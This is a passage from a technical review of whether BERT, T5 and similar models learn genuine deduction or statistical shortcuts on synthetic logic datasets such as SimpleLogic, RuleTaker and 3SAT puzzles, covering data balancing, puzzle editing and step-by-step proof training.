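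The failures on Electricity4 probably reflect the same bias. New vocabulary is an unlikely cause, because the DMax model scores above 90% on Birds and the other Electricity sets, whose vocabulary is also new. It also wouldn't explain why accuracy on Electricity4 falls steadily as models are trained on deeper questions. Electricity4's rules are unusual, however, so this case is less certain than the deletions. RobustLR also gives good evidence of a shortcut, but its own generator encourages that shortcut.

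Failures on the replaced facts in Gaskell and colleagues' edits could reflect either a statistical shortcut or unfamiliar input, because the edits break a regularity of the generator by using a rule form that the models had never seen. The All-At-Once model collapses on five-step proofs mainly because of their length, and the failure on "Dave is quiet" comes from its wording. Failures caused by length or wording make a model unreliable on new puzzles, but they aren't evidence that it answers the original ones without deduction.

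## Rule counts as a shortcut: the SimpleLogic experiments

Every SimpleLogic puzzle uses the same sentence templates and the same 150 adjectives, so unfamiliar wording can't explain a model's errors. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on puzzles generated by one program and tested it on puzzles generated by another. They also removed the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from the training data to test whether BERT had been using it.

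### The puzzles

A SimpleLogic puzzle uses 5 to 30 predicates, which are adjectives that may or may not apply to Alice. It has at least one fact and at most one per predicate. It may have no rules, or up to four times as many rules as predicates. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and the depth of the question ranges from 0 to 6.

Each SimpleLogic puzzle has one question about one predicate, answered under the closed-world assumption. The puzzles don't use "not", so they have no polarity shortcut. Depth is defined as in RuleTaker, including for questions without a proof.

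Zhang and colleagues print one puzzle with three facts (Alice is shiny, tender and lonely) and 66 rules. The question is whether Alice is dull. Three of the rules are enough to prove that she is: lonely people are tame, tame people are friendly, and friendly people are dull. The other 63 rules are distractions, though some provide longer proofs of the same conclusion.

### What BERT could do in principle

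Zhang and colleagues prove that BERT is large enough to solve these puzzles. If it were not, its failures would be little evidence of shortcuts. For a BERT model with n layers, some setting of its parameters solves every SimpleLogic puzzle that requires at most n − 2 steps of reasoning. The standard model, BERT-base, has 12 layers, so it could handle ten steps, and SimpleLogic needs only six.

The proof is by construction, with parameters chosen by hand so that the network carries out forward chaining. The first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot has 63 numbers that identify a predicate and one that records whether the predicate has been proved so far. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.

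Each middle layer then performs one round of forward chaining in two operations. The first uses attention, the mechanism by which one position in the text takes in information from others. Every condition finds the conclusions that match its identifying numbers and copies their truth value. The copy is slightly inexact, with a value between 0.8 and 1 for a proved predicate and between 0 and 0.2 for an unproved one. In the second operation, the layer adds the values of a rule's three conditions to get a sum s and computes

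10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three conditions are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If even one is unproved, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the result is 0. The layer therefore marks a conclusion as proved if and only if all its conditions are proved. In the puzzle above, successive layers would mark "tame", "friendly" and "dull" as proved. The last layer outputs the answer.

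Zhang and colleagues implemented this network, and it solved all puzzles up to depth 10. However, the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, which is no reason to expect that training will find them.

### Two ways to draw the same puzzles

Zhang and colleagues generate training data with two samplers instead of picking uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic puzzles. Large puzzles can be filled in so many more ways than small ones that over 99.99% of a uniform sample would have 30 predicates and 120 rules.

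Rule-Priority (RP) first draws the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, each uniformly from its range. It then generates the facts and rules at random, picks a random predicate as the question, and computes the answer by forward chaining.

Label-Priority (LP) works in the opposite order. It first arranges the predicates in layers and labels each one True or False at random. Every predicate after the first layer then gets a rule whose conditions come from the previous layer and share the predicate's label. The sampler also adds random rules, rejecting any that would derive a False predicate from conditions that are all True. The True predicates in the first layer become the facts.

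Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a puzzle that has six predicates, A to F:

| | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| First | Draw the facts B and C and the rules A ∧ B → D, B → E and B ∧ C → F | Label B, C, E and F True, and A and D False |
| Then | Compute that B, C, E and F are True, and A and D False | Make B and C facts, and draw the same three rules, which fit the labels |

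The puzzle is the same either way. Now suppose each sampler draws a fourth rule, E → A (added for this report). RP accepts it. A becomes True, so A ∧ B → D now applies and D becomes True too. This raises the chance that a random question is True from four in six to certainty. LP rejects the rule because A already has the label False. So an extra rule can change the answers in RP but not in LP.

Both samplers can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, but with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of puzzles at each depth from each sampler. The 2022 version of their paper gives 560,000 puzzles per dataset and the 2023 version gives 280,000, but both report the same accuracies. The smaller number fits the later data description by Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) describes 840,000 puzzles in three equal parts, or 280,000 each.

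### High scores that do not transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT-base model on RP and another on LP, and tested each on both. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

| Depth | RP model on RP | RP model on LP | LP model on RP | LP model on LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
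| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 59.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 |

At depth 6, the model trained on RP puzzles answers 95.5% of RP questions correctly, but 57.3% of LP questions. The model trained on LP puzzles already does badly on RP questions at depth 1.

A model trained on a mixture of the two datasets, in case each lacks something the other provides, reached 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture but was much less accurate at that depth on a slightly different distribution. Zhang and colleagues created this distribution, LP\*, by altering the LP sampler so that predicates tend to have more alternative proofs. On LP\* the model scored 98.1% at depth 0, 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6. They found no sign that adding more kinds of puzzle would eventually produce a model that reasons, although they report only this one attempt.

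Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, because deduction would give the right answer on every puzzle, whichever sampler drew it. That is correct for the whole range of puzzles, but the RP model scores at least 99.3% on LP up to depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, and it is hard to see how it could do that without chaining some rules. In the 2022 version, they respond that BERT never reaches 100%, as one would expect from a model that relies on imperfect statistical features. This is weak evidence, since trained networks make occasional errors for many reasons, and the LP model's own scores at depths 0 and 1 round to 100%. The results are consistent with a model that chains rules correctly for a few steps and, when the chain gets too long, guesses from features that correlate with the answer.

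### Depth also predicts the answer

The LP model's scores on RP have a strange shape. They fall to 53.0% at depth 2 and then climb to 69.2% at depth 6, as if longer proofs were easier. The explanation probably lies in the labels. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of puzzles at each depth, but True and False are not equally common within a depth. An appendix by Enström and colleagues makes it possible to work out the shares for the RP test set:

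| Depth | Share of True answers | Score for always giving the commoner answer | LP-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 97.3% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 29.7% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 23.9% | 76.1% | 69.2% |

The LP model clearly beats a constant answer only at depth 0. Its accuracy recovers at greater depths, but the 69.2% at depth 6 is a worse result than it looks. False becomes the right answer more and more often as depth increases, so a model that mostly answers False at those depths would be expected to show this recovery.

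The definition of depth helps explain the trend. The depth of a provable question is the depth of its shallowest proof, and random theories seldom require long proofs. Vompa and Tammet (2026) point out in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* that paths through randomly drawn rules become exponentially rarer as they get longer. The depth of an unprovable question, however, is the depth of its deepest attempted proof, so one long failed attempt is enough to make the question deep.

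RuleTaker has the opposite trend. Provable facts make up about a third of its questions at depth 0 and nearly all of them at depth 5. A model that tends to answer "no proof" on puzzles that look difficult would therefore do better on RP and worse on RuleTaker.

A model doesn't receive the depth as input, but it could pick up something related to it. Vompa and Tammet count the rounds of forward chaining needed to prove the question or, if it has no proof, to run out of new conclusions. In RP data with equal numbers of unprovable questions at each annotated depth, forward chaining still runs out of new conclusions after a few rounds for most unprovable questions. A theory that keeps yielding new conclusions for many rounds is therefore more likely to go with a True answer, whereas a higher annotated depth is associated with False.

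The RP model's 57.3% on LP is harder to judge, because Enström and colleagues give the share of True answers for LP only overall (49%), not by depth. But the failure to transfer also occurs when the labels are balanced. Vompa and Tammet trained small Llama-style networks on RP puzzles with equal numbers of True and False answers at every depth, and took several other measures against shortcuts. At depth 6, counted in rounds, an eight-layer network scored 95% on RP and 62% on LP, where guessing gives 50%.

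### Why more rules make "True" more likely

Zhang and colleagues attribute the role of rule counts to the monotonicity of entailment, which means that adding sentences to a theory without negation never invalidates existing conclusions. An additional rule can turn a False answer into a True one, as E → A did above, but never the reverse.

In RP, this makes the number of rules a strong clue to the answer. Among puzzles with 38 rules, 49.9% have the answer True, so the number doesn't help there. Among puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% do. A model that answered True whenever a puzzle had more than about 40 rules would get that share of the 80-rule puzzles right without reading them.

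The same argument applies to the number of facts, because a fact amounts to a rule without conditions. Of the RP puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer True. Zhang and colleagues' third example is the branching factor, the average number of predicates in a rule:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length is its number of conditions plus one for its conclusion, and a fact counts as a rule of length 1. The six-predicate puzzle has two facts and three rules of lengths 3, 2 and 3, so its branching factor is (2 + 8) / (2 + 3) = 2. In RP, the share of True answers falls as the branching factor rises.

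Vompa and Tammet measured correlations with the answer in their own RP data, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of rules had a correlation of 0.277. The number of times the predicate in question occurs in the puzzle had a higher correlation, 0.431, which suggests that the number of rules is not the best clue in RP. Like conclusion matching in RuleTaker, this feature depends on both the theory and the question. A feature they also call the branching factor had a correlation of only 0.082, in the opposite direction to the one Zhang and colleagues found. This may be because the two datasets balance their labels differently.

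Zhang and colleagues argue that such patterns should occur in any dataset not deliberately constructed to avoid them. They found that True answers also become more common as the number of rules grows in LP and in uniformly drawn puzzles. Monotonicity can't be the direct cause in LP, because the published procedure assigns the labels before it draws the rules and rejects any rule that would change one. Perhaps the correlation there comes from selecting equal numbers of puzzles at each depth. The correlation also follows a somewhat different curve in each dataset, so a model that has learned the RP curve will misjudge LP puzzles.

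### Taking the clue away

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of RP in which it no longer predicts the answer. They call it RP_balance. Their first requirement was that

Pr(label = True | number of rules = x) = 0.5

for every x. They also wanted each number of rules to be as common as before, and the dataset to stay the same size.

Deleting surplus puzzles achieves the first aim but defeats the other two. RP contained 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, of which only about 170 had the answer False. An even split would keep those and about as many True ones, 339 puzzles in all. It would remove hardly any of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules, so long theories would almost disappear from the training data.

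The solution is to generate far more puzzles than needed and keep a selection with balanced answers. Keeping the original number of 80-rule puzzles but splitting them evenly between True and False requires 1,161 False ones, about seven times as many as RP contained. Zhang and colleagues generated about 5.6 million puzzles, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They balanced the answers only up to 80 rules, a range that covers 90% of RP. Going up to 110 would have required generating more than 100 times as many puzzles as they kept, which implies that at some rule counts in that range fewer than one puzzle in 200 has the answer False. Balancing several features at once takes even more computation.

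### How much BERT relies on the number of rules

The table shows percent accuracy at depth 6, where the differences are largest. The last two rows come from a replication by Enström and colleagues, who retrained BERT with the same settings.

| Experiment | Trained on | RP | RP_balance | Loss | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 7.2 | 57.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | RP_balance | 97.0 | 94.4 | 2.6 | 68.1 |
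| Enström and colleagues | RP | 95.9 | 89.1 | 6.8 | 50.0 |
| Enström and colleagues | RP_balance | 96.9 | 94.1 | 2.8 | 57.2 |

The RP model loses 7.2 points when the number of rules stops being informative. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that this drop "can only be explained by" BERT's use of that number. (The 2023 version leaves out "only".)

The paper's table provides a check on this claim. The model trained on RP_balance also scores 2.6 points lower on RP_balance than on RP. It can't have learned to use rule counts up to 80, because they carried no information in its training data, so RP_balance must be somewhat harder for other reasons. The likely reason is that it contains many more long theories in which the question has no proof.

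Another puzzle printed by Zhang and colleagues, from LP, illustrates why those are hard. It has 36 rules and one fact, that Alice is frail, and asks whether she is disgusted. She would be disgusted if she were blushing or frantic, for example. But every rule that concludes "disgusted", "blushing", "frantic", "fancy" or "gifted" has another of these five among its conditions, and Alice starts with none of them, so none can be proved. To answer False by deduction, a model has to establish this for all the relevant rules, whereas it needs to find only one proof to answer True.

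If the 2.6 points measure the extra difficulty, the remaining 4.6 are a better estimate of how much BERT gained at depth 6 from the number of rules. The replication gives 6.8 − 2.8 = 4.0. With roughly 4,000 test puzzles at each depth, chance variation in the test set shifts each score by about half a point, so the effect looks real. Averaged over all depths, however, the effect is only about 1.5 points in the original experiment and 1.2 in the replication.

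The experiment can't separate the number of rules from properties correlated with it. A puzzle with 80 rules is also a long text with at least 20 predicates, and balancing one of these properties largely balances the others. BERT may have used the length of the text instead of the number of rules. That would still be a shortcut, because length is no better a reason for an answer than the number of rules.

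The effect on transfer is larger. Training on RP_balance instead of RP raises accuracy on LP at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, and from 50.0% to 57.2% in the replication. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that statistical features stop a model from learning the correct function. But the model trained on RP_balance still scores 29 points lower on LP than on RP, and 40 points lower in the replication, so most of the failure to transfer has some other cause.

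Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many other statistical features remaining in the data are responsible, including combinations too complicated to name. That is possible, but their experiments don't test it. The network itself also matters. Vompa and Tammet gave networks with two, four and eight layers the same width and the same RP-based training. The networks with more layers carried over more of what they learned to LP, scoring 54%, 58% and 69% at depth 5.

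### Repeating the experiment

Enström and colleagues replicated the overall pattern. Averaged over all depths, BERT trained on RP scored 98.5% on RP and 84.7% on LP, and BERT trained on LP scored 98.6% on LP and 75.0% on RP. The RP-trained model's accuracy on LP again fell steeply with depth.

Some figures differ widely between the two studies, even though Enström and colleagues used the same hyperparameters and random seeds. At depth 1, their LP model answered 92.5% of the RP questions correctly, while the original scored 66.9%. They attribute such discrepancies to differences in hardware and software. The drop at depth 1 and the exact size of the gain from RP_balance are therefore unreliable. The estimates for the number of rules, 4.6 and 4.0 points, agree much better.

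In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues also report experiments with T5, the type of model ProofWriter is built on. Like BERT, T5 did almost perfectly on the distribution it was trained on and failed badly on others, and it transferred better once the number of rules had been balanced. The main text gives no numbers for these results, so they support the claim that the problem isn't limited to BERT but don't show how large it is in T5.

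### Does this carry over to RuleTaker?

The specific finding about rule counts does not carry over to RuleTaker, which balances its questions within each theory. RP pairs each theory with one random question, so the answer is nearly always True when the theory proves nearly everything. For example, if a long theory proved 28 of its 30 predicates, the RP question would almost certainly be about one of the 28. RuleTaker's method would also include questions about the two exceptions, so the True and False questions would share the same theory and therefore the same number of rules.

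RuleTaker thus shows that a dataset can avoid this correlation without being designed to. Clark and colleagues balanced their questions to get a sensible mixture, and this removed the correlation as a side effect. Monotonicity also fails in the RuleTaker theories that use negation as failure, and the number of rules varies far less than in SimpleLogic.

The tendency of trained models to use clues in the data may well carry over to RuleTaker and ProofWriter. BERT had the capacity to solve every SimpleLogic puzzle by deduction, but it still learned to use the number of rules as a clue. RuleTaker and ProofWriter contain their own clues, such as the polarity of the question and whether any rule has a conclusion that matches it, and balancing the questions within each theory doesn't remove them.

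Sanyal and colleagues generated the RobustLR theories with a modified version of LP. Having read about the SimpleLogic results, they made sure that each training theory had similar numbers of statements with each label. Models could no longer infer the answer from the number of rules, but they still failed on the edited theories, apparently because of a different shortcut.

The equivalent of the RP_balance experiment for RuleTaker would target polarity instead of rule counts. One could sample closed-world D5 theories until there were enough unproven statements for exactly half of the questions to be about provable facts, then train one model on this balanced set and another on the original data, and test both models on both datasets. As in SimpleLogic, the second model would be needed to show how much of any drop in accuracy was due to harder questions.

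## Attempts to remove the shortcuts: balanced data, harder problems and training on single steps

Researchers can try to remove from the training data the clues to the answer that let a model take shortcuts. They can also generate problems on which the clues are of little use, or train the model to take single proof steps instead of giving answers. Most of this work uses SimpleLogic or new datasets rather than RuleTaker and ProofWriter.

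### What balancing costs

Zhang and colleagues removed the number of rules as a clue by generating far more SimpleLogic puzzles than they needed and discarding the surplus. How many more depends on how lopsided the answers are. Suppose that N puzzles in a dataset share a feature value, such as having exactly 80 rules, and that a proportion p of them have the commoner answer. To keep N such puzzles and split them evenly, one needs N/2 with the rarer answer. The dataset supplies only N(1 − p), so the generator has to produce k times as many puzzles, where

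k × N(1 − p) = N/2, and therefore k = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

If the answers are already even, p is 0.5 and k is 1. As p approaches 1, k grows without limit. Combining features pushes p towards 1, as Zhang and colleagues show with three features of RP puzzles:

| Puzzles with | Share of True answers | k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
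| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

(The rounded share in the first row gives 5.4. The printed 5.5 presumably comes from an unrounded one.)

Zhang and colleagues describe this growth as roughly exponential, though they have only three data points and one combination of values. They treat the figures as lower bounds because other combinations could be more unbalanced.

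Zhang and colleagues would have needed over 200 hours to balance the number of rules up to 110, compared with 20 hours for up to 80. At the same speed, generating 55.6 times the original dataset, or about 31 million puzzles, would take about 110 hours. That is a lot of computing time but possible, so the three features in the table don't by themselves justify their conclusion that joint balancing is "infeasible". A better argument is that researchers can't balance features they haven't identified.

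Their method also generates more puzzles than necessary, because it multiplies the size of the whole dataset by the k of the most unbalanced value. The RP sampler sets the numbers of facts and rules first, so it could generate extra puzzles only for the counts that need them.

By the same formula, balancing ProofWriter would probably take far fewer extra questions. In closed-world D5, an estimated 60% of the questions with "not" are False, so k is 1.25 and removing the polarity clue should take only about a quarter more questions. For conclusion matching, when a D5 question concerns a fact that the theory either states or has a rule for, that fact is provable about 75% of the time in theories without negation, so k is 2.

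For the remaining questions, where the theory neither states the fact nor has a rule that concludes it, p is 1 and k is infinite. Sampling can't balance these questions because the feature logically determines the answer, so a dataset about deduction can't meet Gardner and colleagues' standard for such features.

### Editing puzzles instead of discarding them

Most of the time spent balancing data goes to waiting for rare puzzles to turn up by chance. Vompa and Tammet avoid much of this wait by editing SimpleLogic puzzles until the answer flips, then training on both versions.

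The starting set has 50,000 True and 50,000 False RP puzzles at each depth from 0 to 6, where depth is the number of rounds of forward chaining. The number of rounds therefore no longer predicts the answer. Balancing the rounds does not necessarily balance RuleTaker's annotated depth, which depends on failed proof attempts instead.

The edits change the answer while leaving simple counts almost the same. In an invented example, Alice is shiny, shiny people are tame, tame people are dull, and the question is whether she is dull. Replacing the last rule with "gloomy people are dull" makes the answer False, because nothing shows that Alice is gloomy. The puzzle still has two rules, and one still has "dull" as its conclusion.

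RP puzzles often contain several proofs of the same statement, so one replacement may not be enough to make it unprovable. Vompa and Tammet's program keeps removing rules or facts until no proof is left, while preserving as much depth as possible. It usually replaces each removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but doesn't restore the proof. To make an unprovable statement provable, the program adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion.

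The table shows correlations with a True answer in RP, before and after the program adds the edited puzzles:

| Feature | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the predicate in question | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Number of rules that conclude it | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

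The strongest clue before and after editing is the number of rules that conclude the predicate in question, which is closely related to conclusion matching in RuleTaker. The correlations in the last column are small mainly because those in the two sets of puzzles are opposite and cancel out. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model could learn to tell edited puzzles from original ones and apply the right correlation to each.

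They also give a mathematical reason why paired puzzles should discourage shortcuts. Let φ be a list of simple counts for a puzzle, and suppose a model computes a weighted sum w · φ and answers True if it is high enough. If a pair of puzzles with opposite answers differs in these counts by Δφ, then separating the pair by a margin ε requires

‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖.

The more alike the two puzzles are, the larger the weights must be, and standard training methods penalise large weights. The argument applies only to models that add up simple counts, while a transformer can combine the counts in more complicated ways.

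The edited puzzles helped some models much more than others. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer networks on RP and tested their direct answers on LP, up to depth 6. Adding the edited puzzles raised accuracy by an average of 7.1 points (±3.0) for networks that also learned to write out proof steps. For networks trained on answers alone, the effect was −0.6 points (±7.8). Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network which can learn only from the clues cannot learn from puzzles without them.

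This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose BERT model transferred better to LP after they balanced the number of rules. But their gain was 10.8 points at depth 6 and only about 3 points averaged over all depths, which is well within the margin of error for Vompa and Tammet's answer-only networks.

Editing takes relatively little computation. Vompa and Tammet made a new set of edited puzzles for each of the 15 passes through the training data, which took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, or 240 core-hours. Zhang and colleagues used 800 core-hours to balance the number of rules alone. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and Vompa and Tammet's figure excludes balancing by depth.

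### Why random theories are mostly easy

A balanced dataset can still consist mostly of easy puzzles. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) argue in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* that generating theories at random usually produces mostly easy puzzles, even in a language that can express very hard ones.

They work with satisfiability. A theory is satisfiable if there is a way to assign true or false to its statements so that every sentence in the theory holds. Any question about what follows from a theory can be turned into a question about satisfiability. For example, if a theory contains "Alan is rough" and "All rough people are green", adding "Alan is not green" makes it unsatisfiable, which proves that Alan is green.

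In the version called 3SAT, each sentence requires at least one of three statements to hold, any of which can be negated. For example, one of Richardson and Sabharwal's food puzzles includes "If carrot and not steak then apples", which means "no carrot, or steak, or apples". No known method solves every 3SAT problem quickly, but many individual problems are easy.

RuleTaker's rules can express any 3SAT problem, but its generator seldom produces a hard one. Richardson and Sabharwal ran the solver Z3 on the data and counted conflicts, the points at which the solver had to undo an earlier assumption. RuleTaker problems had an average of 0.0 conflicts and a median of zero decisions, the points at which the solver has to choose a value for a statement. A typical RuleTaker problem can therefore be solved by repeatedly applying rules to known facts, without trial and error.

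### Finding hard theories with 3SAT

Whether a random 3SAT problem has a solution depends largely on the ratio

α = number of sentences / number of different statements.

Nearly every problem is satisfiable when α is low, because there are few constraints, and almost none are when it is high. At either extreme, a model can guess the answer by counting sentences. This clue arises in the same way as the rule-count clue in SimpleLogic, since adding a sentence can make a satisfiable theory unsatisfiable but never the reverse.

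About half of the problems in the critical region in between are satisfiable, and problems there also tend to be the hardest for solvers. Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their problems from where the satisfiable share is between 40% and 60%. The balancing formula gives a k of at most 1.25 there, so choosing hard problems also removes most of the counting clue with almost no extra effort.

To make a problem, their program picks a number of sentences that gives a suitable α. For each sentence, it draws three different statements, negates some at random, and fills in an English template. One dataset has rules about food, with 5 to 12 statements per problem. Another has rules about occupations, such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker", and applies them to several named people, which gives up to 70 statements. The food problems average 3.4 conflicts and the occupation problems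 7.6.

Richardson and Sabharwal tested whether hard training data help by training T5-large on ten-statement food problems chosen in three ways. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent on problems with five to ten statements.

| Training problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the two extremes of α | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| At random from a wide range of α | 89.7 | 78.7 |
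| From the critical region | 92.4 | 86.4 |

Training on randomly sampled problems was hardly better than training only on the extremes. The model trained on hard problems did best even on the easy ones, where counting sentences should work well. Counting can't explain its score of 86.4% on the hard problems, because sentence counts are of very little use in the critical region, but other clues could explain part of it.

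With about 150,000 training examples covering all sizes from 5 to 12 statements, T5 averaged 93.4% on hard problems about food and 94.7% on those about occupations. Transformers can evidently learn much harder problems than RuleTaker contains if they train on such problems.

### What the hard problems leave open

Richardson and Sabharwal also tested models trained on ProofWriter's open-world D3 data, which they call RuleTaker. They generated a harder test set in the same language by allowing a statement to occur more than once in a 3SAT sentence. "A or A or A" is then the fact A, and "A or A or B" becomes a rule with one condition. The theories contain only five to seven different statements, so they are no larger than ordinary ones.

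| Model | Ordinary test set | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 97.5% | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 59.6% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 43.0% | 50.0% |

The large drop may not be due to shortcuts, because a model that had learned forward chaining perfectly could also fail. For example, an invented theory might contain the rules "If Bob is kind then Bob is green" and "If Bob is not kind then Bob is green". In classical logic Bob must be green, since he is either kind or not. But forward chaining can't apply either rule, because neither condition is stated or derived, so the ProofWriter label would be Unknown.

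Models have almost no chance to learn such arguments by cases from the training data. When Richardson and Sabharwal relabelled the data with solvers based on classical logic, only about 1% of the labels changed, and they attribute those changes to errors in the dataset. The hard test set therefore shows how narrow RuleTaker-style training is, but not how the models answer the ordinary questions.

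Training on hard problems doesn't make a model reliable on larger ones either. The T5 model trained on 5 to 12 statements scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 statements, 72.7% with 30, 61.4% with 40 and 51.8% with 50, where guessing gives 50%. Text length may explain part of the decline, since some of these problems exceed the 512 tokens that T5 handled in its original training. But even with 20 statements, accuracy was well below the 93.4% average for the sizes in the training data.

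The critical region doesn't guarantee that any particular problem is hard. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, raise this objection and describe a way to build problems with a known minimum difficulty. It works for simple kinds of sentence, such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", which can be drawn as arrows between properties. A set of such sentences is contradictory only if the arrows form certain paths. One of their examples is:

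- Every artist is a beekeeper.
- Every beekeeper is a carpenter.
- No carpenter is a dentist.
- Some artist is a dentist.

The arrows lead from artist to beekeeper to carpenter to "not a dentist", which contradicts the last sentence. The program makes a harder problem by creating a longer path and adding random sentences, checking that they don't create a shorter contradiction. It makes a satisfiable counterpart by reversing one arrow. For example, it could replace the second sentence with "Every carpenter is a beekeeper", so that some artist could be a dentist without contradiction.

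Like Vompa and Tammet's edits, this produces problems that look similar but have different answers, but it also sets a minimum proof length. Schlegel and colleagues found that transformers did surprisingly well on their datasets overall. Closer analysis suggested that the models had overfitted to the generator's settings instead of learning the logic, so problems of controlled difficulty can have their own superficial patterns.

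### Writing the whole proof

Training on balanced or hard datasets still gives a model feedback only on its final answer. Training it to write proofs also gives it feedback on the steps, which might make it less likely to rely on shortcuts. Enström and colleagues tested this on SimpleLogic with BART, a pretrained text-generating model similar in size to BERT.

Their whole-proof model writes a proof as one string that ends in TRUE or FALSE. Unlike ProofWriter's All-At-Once model, it gives the answer last, so the steps it has already written could inform the answer. Their step-by-step model writes one rule at a time and works with a conventional program. The table compares the percent accuracy of both models at depth 6 with that of the BERT models Enström and colleagues trained.

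| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 95.9 | 78.1 | 99.97 |
| RP | LP | 50.0 | 63.4 | 100 |
| RP_balance | LP | 57.2 | 71.6 | 100 |
| LP | RP | 69.9 | 76.5 | 99.49 |

The whole-proof model transfers somewhat better than BERT at this depth, but the 76.5% in the last row is misleading, since always answering False would score about 76%. The model's recall, the share of questions with the answer True that it identifies, is only 3% in that row, compared with 100% at depths 0 and 1, 74% at depth 2 and 35% at depth 3.

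Enström and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to answer False when a puzzle is deep. It may instead start a proof, make a mistake partway through and output False, as it would after a correct search that found no proof. Either way, the high accuracy at depth 6 doesn't come from correct proofs.

The whole-proof model trained on RP makes the opposite mistake. On LP it answers True to 43% of the questions whose answer is False, compared with 27% for the model trained on RP_balance (both figures calculated from the published error rates). This is consistent with the RP model still associating a large number of rules with a True answer. But the model trained on RP_balance also scores higher on RP itself, 88.7% over all depths compared with 84.5%, even though the number of rules is a useful clue there. The balanced data may therefore also improve training for reasons unrelated to that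 clue.

### Writing one step at a time

The step-by-step model receives the puzzle and outputs a rule whose conditions the facts already meet. The program checks the rule, adds its conclusion to the facts and returns the updated puzzle to the model. In the SimpleLogic puzzle about whether Alice is dull, the model might first select the rule that lonely people are tame. The program then adds "tame" to the facts, which lets the model select the rule that tame people are friendly. The model outputs True once it finds the predicate in question among the facts, and False when it finds no other rule that applies.

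Over all depths, the model scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test data. Its lowest score at a single depth was 99.25%, when it was trained on LP and tested on RP_balance at depth 6. More than 99% of its proofs had no faulty or missing steps.

The change in task helps explain why the usual clues no longer do harm. A model may be able to use the number of rules to guess that an answer is True, but that number doesn't help it pick one rule out of 60. A shortcut could still affect when the model stops, for example if it answered False too early in puzzles with few rules. Enström and colleagues found that the model stopped too early in at most 0.021% of cases.

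However, the step-by-step model had several advantages besides learning single steps. SimpleLogic's 840,000 puzzles yielded 3,986,165 step examples, and Enström and colleagues acknowledge that the extra data probably account for part of the improvement. They also say that failed proofs may have been hard for the whole-proof model to learn. The two models also learned from different kinds of proof, because the whole proofs were produced by working backwards from the question and the single steps by forward chaining.

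The program also does much of the deduction, mainly by keeping track of what has been proved. The model therefore only has to solve a one-step problem each time, and even ordinary BERT, trained on RP, got nearly all the one-step problems in LP right. The program can also reject a bad step and request another, but this mattered far less, since the model proposed a rule that was missing from the puzzle or didn't apply in fewer than 1% of proofs. By working one step at a time, the combined system avoids the shortcuts, but that doesn't mean BART has learned to chain rules by itself.

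### The Iterative model

ProofWriter's Iterative model is a useful comparison because it had neither the extra training data nor a program to check its steps. Tafjord and colleagues trained it on fewer examples than the All-At-Once model, according to the earlier estimate, and T5 generates each new conclusion itself.

The Iterative model was not trained on D5, but it answered 98.9% of D5's depth-5 questions correctly in the closed-world version and 98.8% in the open-world version. Its proofs were correct for 87.8% and 86.4% of these questions, respectively, whereas the All-At-Once model trained on D3 got most of its proofs wrong. Training on single steps can therefore help with longer proofs without a larger training set or a symbolic checker.

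Deriving everything that follows from a theory is an even stronger test, because a model can guess True or False from a clue, but no simple clue reveals a full set of nine or ten conclusions. The Iterative model produced exactly the right set for 93.9% of the closed-world D5 theories and 94.8% of the open-world ones. A version of T5 trained to list all the conclusions at once did so for 44.6% and 48.9%.

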